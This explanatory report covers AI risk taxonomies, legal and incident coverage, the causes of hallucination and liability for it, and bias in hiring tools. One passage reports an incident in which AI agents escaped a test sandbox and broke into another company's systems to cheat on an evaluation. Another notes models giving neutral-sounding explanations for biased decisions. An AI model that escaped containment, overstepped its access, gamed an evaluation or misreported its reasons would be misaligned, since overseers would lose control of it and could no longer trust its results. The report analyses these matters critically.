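| Hallucination | Malfunction | Misinformation | No place | Confabulation |
| Bias | Malfunction | Representation and toxicity | No place | Harmful bias |
| Copyright | Systemic, if anywhere | Socioeconomic harm, as lost income for creators | No place | Intellectual property |
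| Displacement | Systemic | Socioeconomic harm | No place | No place |
| Surveillance | Malicious use, if the watching is an abuse | Malicious use, or information and safety | Malicious use, if it entrenches a tyranny | Data privacy, in part |
| Existential risk | Malicious use or malfunction | No category of its own | All four routes | Weapons information only |

The NIST list would suit a company's compliance officer better than the four routes to catastrophe, which would be more useful to an official planning for loss of control. Some schemes have narrower uses. AIR 2024, for example, extracts 314 types of risk from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. This makes it useful for comparing rules, but it would leave out any harm that no government or company had written about.

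*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation working with foreign experts, gives existential risk its own category among five areas arranged by impact. It recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, long-term monitoring for slow changes in employment and education, and testing before release where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. The areas can overlap. For example, a criminal's use of AI to build a biological weapon could belong under "misuse and criminal risks" or "catastrophic and existential risks". The report acknowledges that a single incident often falls into several areas.

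A taxonomy can also describe each risk along several dimensions instead of giving it a single category. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls the existing groupings of catastrophic risk fairly subjective and proposes seven dimensions. The most useful for the six problems is "competency", which separates systems that succeed at something people do not want, as with the Nanchang cameras, from systems that fail at something people do want, as with the ChatGPT citations. Chin also separates first-order effects, such as mass unemployment, from second-order ones, such as the political unrest that might follow.

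Classifying risks by dimension still requires judgement. Chin classifies the reach of chemical, biological and nuclear risks as "internalized", which the paper defines as harm confined mainly to those directly involved in the activity. Most victims of a released pathogen would have had no part in making it, so another analyst could easily choose the opposite label.

All these schemes help people find and name risks, but few show how to measure them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* criticizes the MIT repository for this. An auditor who finds "unequal performance across groups" listed there still has to decide which groups to compare, what data to use, and how large a gap is unacceptable.

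### What laws cover

MIT and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, have also used MIT's 24 subdomains to examine laws and policies. CSET maintains AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 documents from the archive as of 23 March 2026.

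*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which a language model coded over 950 documents. The team compared five models with six human reviewers. According to CSET, the comparison used six documents, and the team then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Six documents is a small test for a job of this size, and a fuller validation study was still under way when MIT published the map.

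According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *risk subdomain* analysis, the documents most often cover these five subjects:

- security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems
- governance failure
- lack of capability or robustness
- loss of privacy
- lack of transparency

The second item deserves little weight because the model tends to record coverage wherever a document uses the language of governance, as laws and policies naturally do. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned readers not to rely on that result at all.

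The least covered subjects are the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. The devaluation of human work and culture is the subdomain closest to the complaints of novelists and illustrators. Of the six problems, surveillance is relatively well covered, at least as a privacy issue.

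Those writers still have legal recourse, however. AGORA collects documents about AI, so it would normally leave out general employment law and ordinary copyright statutes, such as the one Bartz sued under. Low coverage in the map may mean that lawmakers have neglected a problem, or that they dealt with it long before AI. High coverage can also mislead, because most of the documents come from the United States and many are proposals that never became law.

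A smaller exercise had a similar result for economic harms. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 governance instruments against 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions backed by enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. One person assigned the scores, but the scale does distinguish enforceable provisions from passing mentions.

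### What incident records contain

Recorded incidents show another pattern. The AI Incident Database has machine-generated codes for 988 incidents under MIT's two schemes. The table compares these incidents with the risks that experts had written about by 2025.

| Domain | Share of risks in the repository | Share of 988 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% |
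| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harm, combined | 26% | 4% at most |

The incident and repository totals for system safety match only by coincidence. Of the 261 incidents in that domain, 253 involved systems that were unreliable or not capable enough, while such systems account for only about a third of the domain in the repository. The other eight incidents covered all the domain's other risks, including AI systems with dangerous capabilities or goals of their own.

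Fraud, by contrast, is more prominent in incidents than in the repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which covers a larger set of incidents, attributes 35% of them to malicious actors, and 57% of those reported in 2025. Of its 426 malicious incidents, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, a subdomain that makes up 5% of the repository. Rao and colleagues found that developers overlook it too. They examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers post with their models on the website Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Developers who wrote their own concentrated on bias and technical safety.

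The incident counts are not a reliable ranking of harms. Anyone can submit a report, and a faked video of a politician is easier to notice and write about than a job that IBM never advertised. The tracker has recorded no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* explains that its ratings apply to single incidents and so miss harms that build up across many events, with labour displacement as its example. Human extinction is missing from the counts because it has not happened.

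The classification also hides some overlap. In *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge that each incident is assigned to one domain even when it spans several. A face-matching error that leads police to wrongly arrest a Black man could count as discrimination, a privacy violation or an unreliable system. Whichever domain the coder picks, the totals for the other two will be slightly too low.

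### Who chooses the categories

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that no taxonomy is neutral. Institutions build taxonomies for their own purposes, and what they choose to name affects which harms get attention and who has to deal with them. Companies prefer terms such as "mitigations" and "safeguards", which suggest that risk is a technical fault inside a model. This framing makes laboratories and the specialists who test their systems responsible, and it draws attention away from people's rights and who should compensate them.

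Their best example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to look for data that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Press reports described a "rogue" agent and an "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope but listed several human decisions about the test's design and set-up that had contributed to the incident. OpenAI later said that one of its teams had noticed in May that an agent from the experiment was using the internet.

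MIT's causal scheme would not settle who was at fault. A coder working from the headlines would enter "AI" as the cause, while one working from the list of design decisions could enter "human". Because the repository records risks as their sources present them, it also adopts their framing. The labels in the domain scheme affect framing too. Putting surveillance under "malicious actors" makes it look like something criminals and dictators do, and draws attention away from lawful police cameras.

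The criticism is sound, but it applies to every way of discussing AI risk, including newspaper headlines. A published taxonomy at least has definitions that critics can inspect and reject. Anyone can freely copy and re-sort MIT's data, and in its causal coding MIT attributes nearly as many risks to people as to AI systems. Domino and Weedon themselves accept that a causal taxonomy can help identify where someone could intervene.

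Applying a common scheme can also show which risks are neglected. MIT applied one list to a thousand documents and found little on the devaluation of human work or the concentration of power. Expert categories also seem to partly match public concerns. *Move Fast and Mend Things* found counterparts in Reddit users' comments for MIT's subdomains on false information and surveillance, but none for the welfare of AI systems.

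This defence works only for harms already on the list. MIT's map can show that few AI policies address the devaluation of creative work, but it has no figure for copyright because copyright has no category. The team has changed its scheme before and could easily add one, but someone would first have to persuade them that disputes over who owns a work count as risks.

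## Why do language models state falsehoods, and who answers for the damage?

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid harmful output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to both stages. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

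"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes a test using the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. He and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

A model trained on enough text seldom writes "Greatings", because spelling follows patterns it can learn. It can't infer a person's birthday this way, since nothing in the name indicates the date. If the model never saw that birthday in training, it can only produce a plausible-looking date.

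Kalai and colleagues turn this intuition into a proof by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into true and false. Any language model can be used for sorting because it gives every statement a probability, and a tester can count statements above a cut-off as true. If the test uses an even mixture of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. Two corrections lower this minimum. One is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated, which pretraining encourages.

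The minimum error rate depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training data. This comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well remember the dates it saw once, but their number indicates how many others it never saw.

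Language models can state falsehoods even if every sentence in their training data is true. Real data also contain errors, which models copy. Other mistakes come from the way a model represents text. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes words in chunks instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and found one.

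The theory fits invented references less well. Authors and publishers mention a book or article in many places, so few titles should appear only once, yet models often make up references. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. The same may be true of court decisions, such as those ChatGPT invented in the Avianca case.

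### Why guessing pays

The floor applies only to pretraining. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and post-training could in principle teach a model to do something similar. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

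On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini, so it would rank higher on accuracy alone. But o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. Suppose the tester wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

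*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.) A model that is 60% confident should then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
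|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on four frontier models with a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, compared the answers and declined to reply if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. When the question included a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by refusing every question.

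The experiment confirms that ordinary scoring favours guessing, but it can't show how much of today's hallucination comes from developers trying to raise those scores. People also rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Someone asking for help with a pub quiz would accept a guess that would be dangerous from a hospital's drug-dosing system.

### What the 2026 rates mean

A model can fail to answer correctly by stating something false or by declining to answer, and a good measure has to separate the two. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were each right 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

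Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, to measure this difference. Their company, Artificial Analysis, publishes three figures for each model. *Accuracy* is the percentage of all questions the model gets right. The *net score* is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right.

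The third figure, the hallucination rate, is easy to misread because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong and leaves about 9% unanswered or only partly answered, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) lists it among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. Its other columns below are based on that and on its net score, which is lower than Fable's.

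| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered | Published or implied hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45% or more | about 2% at most | between a third and just over half | 4% |

Which model is better depends on the user. A researcher who can check answers might prefer Fable, while a hospital might prefer a system that rarely states falsehoods. A low hallucination rate alone doesn't make a model better, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

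Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, June 2026) quotes a hallucination rate of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from Artificial Analysis. CodingFleet (2026) gives 9.3% for the same model on a test by the company Vectara. Vectara asks models to summarise a text they are given, which is much easier than recalling obscure facts, as the Artificial Analysis test requires. Artificial Analysis also leaves out the cases that the model got right when it calculates its rate, while Vectara includes them.

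The wording of a question also affects how often models hallucinate. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which contains questions about concepts that do not exist, models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Some apparent hallucinations are faults in the test, because an answer key may leave out a valid answer, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out.

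Developers publish their own error figures in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. On real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on, OpenAI found at least one major false claim in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version, released in 2025, compared with 22% for the older o3. The company also reported that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on questions about medicine, law and finance (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*). That reduction is hard to interpret without the predecessor's rate.

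### Why better models still make mistakes

Models have improved a lot. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were wrong almost as often as they were right (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By April 2026 the top score had risen to 33, and Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on a harder set of questions. Larger models retain more facts, and models that search the web don't have to rely on memory.

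Models that use search can still hallucinate, because they can misread a source or add claims it doesn't support. Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures are for older tools, but even the best search can't find answers to some questions. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a model can avoid error on those questions only by declining to answer.

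More capable models do not automatically abstain more. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score. Its card for Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model gave a confident answer although it was unsure, as Anthropic put it. (Deliberate deception by a model is a separate problem.)

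Language models make some errors even on easy questions. Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* measures the share of easy questions a model answers correctly every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. Rarer errors can be harder to catch, because people have less reason to check a system that is usually right.

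### Lawyers, airlines and search engines

Courts already expected lawyers to check what they filed, so they needed no new law to deal with invented citations. In the Avianca case, the lawyers made matters worse by standing by the invented decisions when challenged and supplying supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, records that the judge found bad faith and made the lawyers write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

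Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). He therefore added about five cases a day, though some may be older decisions. The database leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

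Penalties vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, while Voss reports that two lawyers who had cited 15 non-existent cases were ordered to pay more than $110,000. Public lawyers make the same mistake. According to the Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), two English High Court judges in November 2026 criticised a senior crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary precedent, which apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

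However, discipline works best on people who have a licence to lose. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the decisions in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. Some errors also survive checking. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but still described real cases inaccurately. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

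A deployer may be liable for *negligence*, or failing to take reasonable care. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Another page on the site contradicted this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline gave no evidence of how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. The reasoning would still apply to one, because a company is responsible for the information on its website.

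Defamation law protects people from false statements that damage their reputation. In 2023 ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that did not involve him. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because of OpenAI's warnings. Walters had also failed to show negligence and had conceded that he suffered no actual loss. The ruling does not settle what would happen if the reader believed the claim and an employer acted on it.

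On 28 May 2026, a Munich court gave less weight to warnings. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had linked two publishers to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the system had confused the publishers with other companies. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court held Google directly liable and issued an interim injunction.

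German courts had long shielded search engines that merely display other people's pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) lists the judges' reasons for denying Google that protection: the overviews use their own words, they contain claims found in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The court also dismissed the argument that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Each further violation could cost Google up to €250,000. Google said it would appeal. An injunction to stop repeating a claim is easier to win than damages.

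*Consumer protection* law deals mainly with what companies say about their products. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patient records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated any such rate in future. This requirement is useful because hallucination rates depend heavily on the test used.

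EU law also directly requires accuracy in some cases. The EU's data protection regulation requires personal data to be accurate, and in 2025 the privacy group noyb cited this rule in a complaint that ChatGPT had falsely described a Norwegian man as a child murderer. The rule covers only falsehoods about identifiable people. The EU's AI Act separately requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but that category does not normally include general chatbots.

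### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers all software for the first time, including standalone programs (Wolf Theiss, *Software, digital products and AI*). Claimants can also recover damages for psychological harm (Covington, 2025), and companies cannot exclude or limit their liability by contract (Reed Smith).

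The directive has been in force since December 2024. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to write the new rules into national law. Pinsent Masons notes that the 1985 rules will still cover products that went on the market before then, so a chatbot released in November 2026 would normally fall under them. If a country misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

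A bigger limit for hallucination cases is which kinds of damage the directive covers. It compensates people for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Its recitals exclude purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt or a business that lost money after following false advice. It does not cover damage to reputation either.

It is also unclear whether a false answer counts as a defect. The new directive's recitals state that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer could cite that ruling. The injured person could reply that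 the fault lay in the software, which now counts as a product. No court has had the chance to decide this under the directive.

### Errors nobody sues over, and the duty to check

All these laws work best when one identifiable person suffers a substantial loss. Google may well be right that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate, as it told reporters (Security Management, 2026), but a small error rate can still do a lot of harm in total. At the 4.8% rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5, a million responses would include 48,000 with a major false claim. If each wasted ten minutes of a reader's time, the total loss would be 8,000 hours, and no single reader would have a reason to sue. This is Shavell's problem of losses too small and scattered for lawsuits to deter.

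A regulator could instead set a maximum error rate, but it would first have to choose a test, and GPT-5.5 scored 86% on one and 9.3% on another. A strict limit would also encourage developers to make models refuse too many questions. It would probably be easier to require companies to publish separate figures for how often their models answer correctly, answer incorrectly and don't answer in particular uses, such as medical advice.

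Disclaimers create a different gap. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" leaves users to check its answers. That is reasonable for a lawyer with access to a case database, but less so for someone without a lawyer, who may be using the chatbot because checking the law is difficult. The notice does nothing for people like Walters or the Munich publishers, who were not using the system and never agreed to check anything.

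## What makes an AI system biased, and which law applies?

A rejected job applicant can't tell from the rejection alone whether an AI system is biased, because a fair system can send the same one. To detect bias, someone has to compare the results for many people, and the answer depends on what they compare. Laws against discrimination are decades older than AI hiring tools and already cover them. Applicants still have to prove that the software put their group at a disadvantage, and judges have to decide whether the employer or the software company is responsible.

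### Where the bias comes from

Some systems are biased because their training data include too few people from one group. This is one reason some face-recognition systems have made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Collecting more varied data can help.

More data will not remove a system's bias if the *labels*, the answers it learns to reproduce, record past discrimination. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp, 2020) cites Amazon's résumé scorer as an example of software that amplified human prejudice. The scorer would probably have learned the same bias from another ten years of the company's résumés. Any tool that looks for people who resemble the current staff carries this risk. In 2018, men made up 81% of Microsoft's technical workforce and 79% of Google's, according to the law review article *Automating Discrimination*.

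Deleting race and sex from the data is not enough either, because other details can act as *proxies* for them. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous résumés, naming an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or another college, such as Georgetown or Emory. This line biased language models' decisions. The bias could also reflect a college's prestige or region, but it shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signals for race.

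The last source of bias is the choice of what to predict. Nobody can measure whether someone will be a good employee, so developers use a substitute, such as a manager's ratings or how long people stay. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examines the risks of these choices by companies that sell hiring tests. Criminal courts have a similar problem, because programs said to predict crime usually predict arrests. If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents are more likely to be arrested for the same offences. Even a program that predicted arrests perfectly would then overstate how much crime they commit compared with people in other districts.

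### Unequal accuracy and unequal outcomes

A system can be less accurate for one group, or it can select a smaller share of that group's members. MIT's taxonomy lists these as separate subdomains, and either can occur without the other. A hiring tool could select 20% of men and 20% of women but choose the women almost at random. Another tool could judge men and women equally accurately and still select a larger share of the men, because a larger share of them had the required qualification.

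Unequal accuracy can also cause unequal outcomes. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) explains that people who are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, few members of a harder-to-predict group will score high enough, even if they are as likely as other applicants to do the job well.

### Why measures of fairness conflict

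In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, using records from Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct, as Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). The measures are linked by a formula:

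FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- ***p***, the *base rate*, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- **FNR**, the *false negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rated low-risk.
- **FPR**, the *false positive rate*, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool rated high-risk.

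Suppose two groups have 1,000 defendants each, with base rates of 50% and 20%. For both groups, the tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high-risk (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
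| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups by the first two measures, yet someone in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as their counterpart in group B. The developer could bring group A's false positive rate down to 5%, but the groups would then differ on at least one of the first two measures. If the PPV stayed at 80%, the tool would miss 400 of group A's 500 reoffenders. If it still caught 400 of them, a high-risk rating would be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% in group B.

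A better tool would narrow the gap. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%. The ratio would still be four to one, because it depends only on the base rates when both groups have the same PPV and FNR. In Broward County, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

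*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. The first of its three conditions is calibration within each group, so that about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. It can come close only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it covers human judges too.

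Someone therefore has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more. A defence lawyer may care most about false positives, because they can keep a harmless person in jail, while a victims' group may care most about false negatives. An engineer can reduce the total number of errors, but how to distribute the rest is a value judgement. The formula also takes the base rates as given. If heavier policing inflates the 51% figure, part of the gap comes from the records and could be avoided.

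### Language models as recruiters

Economists test for discrimination by sending employers applications that differ only in the name. In the largest such US study, researchers sent about 83,000 applications, and employers were 2.1 percentage points less likely to contact applicants with distinctively Black names. Researchers now run the same test on language models, which can assess hundreds of thousands of résumés quickly.

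Four recent experiments gave models different hiring tasks. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview each candidate, and included details such as the company's name and culture. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models each answer "yes" or "no" to 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white, plus further pairs for gender. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary.

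| Experiment | Output | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| VoxDev | Score out of 100 | GPT-3.5, compared with white men: Black women +0.38, white women +0.22, Black men −0.30 |
| Karvonen and Marks | Interview or not | Gaps of up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | Callback or not | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92; later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names (by up to 3.01) and women (by up to 5.80) |
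| Keita and colleagues | Estimated salary | Men's versions 0.98% to 2.82% higher |

The results conflict even within the same family of models. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in the first experiment, but favoured men for callbacks in the third and for salary in the fourth. The prompts differed, and the exact versions of the model may have too, so a claim that GPT-3.5 favours men or women means little unless it names the task.

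Even small gaps in scores can affect a candidate's chances. If an employer advanced only candidates who scored at least 80, the fraction of a point that separated Black men from white men in the first experiment would lower Black men's chances of advancing by 1.4 percentage points. The gap for Black women would raise their chances by 1.7 percentage points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training overcorrected the bias in the training data in earlier models and moved closer to neutral in later ones. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found a slight preference for women and non-white candidates, and they suspect post-training caused it. But Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5, so their evidence about the earlier generation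 is limited.

Other studies add to the disagreement. In a University of Washington study, models that ranked résumés favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. By contrast, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a study of 22 models and 70 professions in which nearly all models preferred women.

Studies disagree partly because researchers change different things in the résumés. Keita and colleagues' male and female versions differed in name, title, pronouns and wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up on 300 résumés, they kept the wording the same. The male name, title and pronouns then raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where they detected this effect, it explained between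 a third and three-fifths of the salary gap.

Karvonen and Marks' results are the most worrying for an employer that wants to test a tool before using it. Models that showed little bias in a simple test became biased when the prompt included a real company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Warnings against discrimination did not prevent this, and the models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions. Karvonen and Marks cut the gaps between racial and gender groups to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, by finding the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender and setting them to a neutral midpoint for each candidate. An employer would need access to a model's internals to do the same, and most commercial chatbots do not offer it.

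### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other statutes cover age and disability. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes one group. Under Title VII, an employer can defend such a practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but can still lose if it refused an equally good alternative that would have done less harm.

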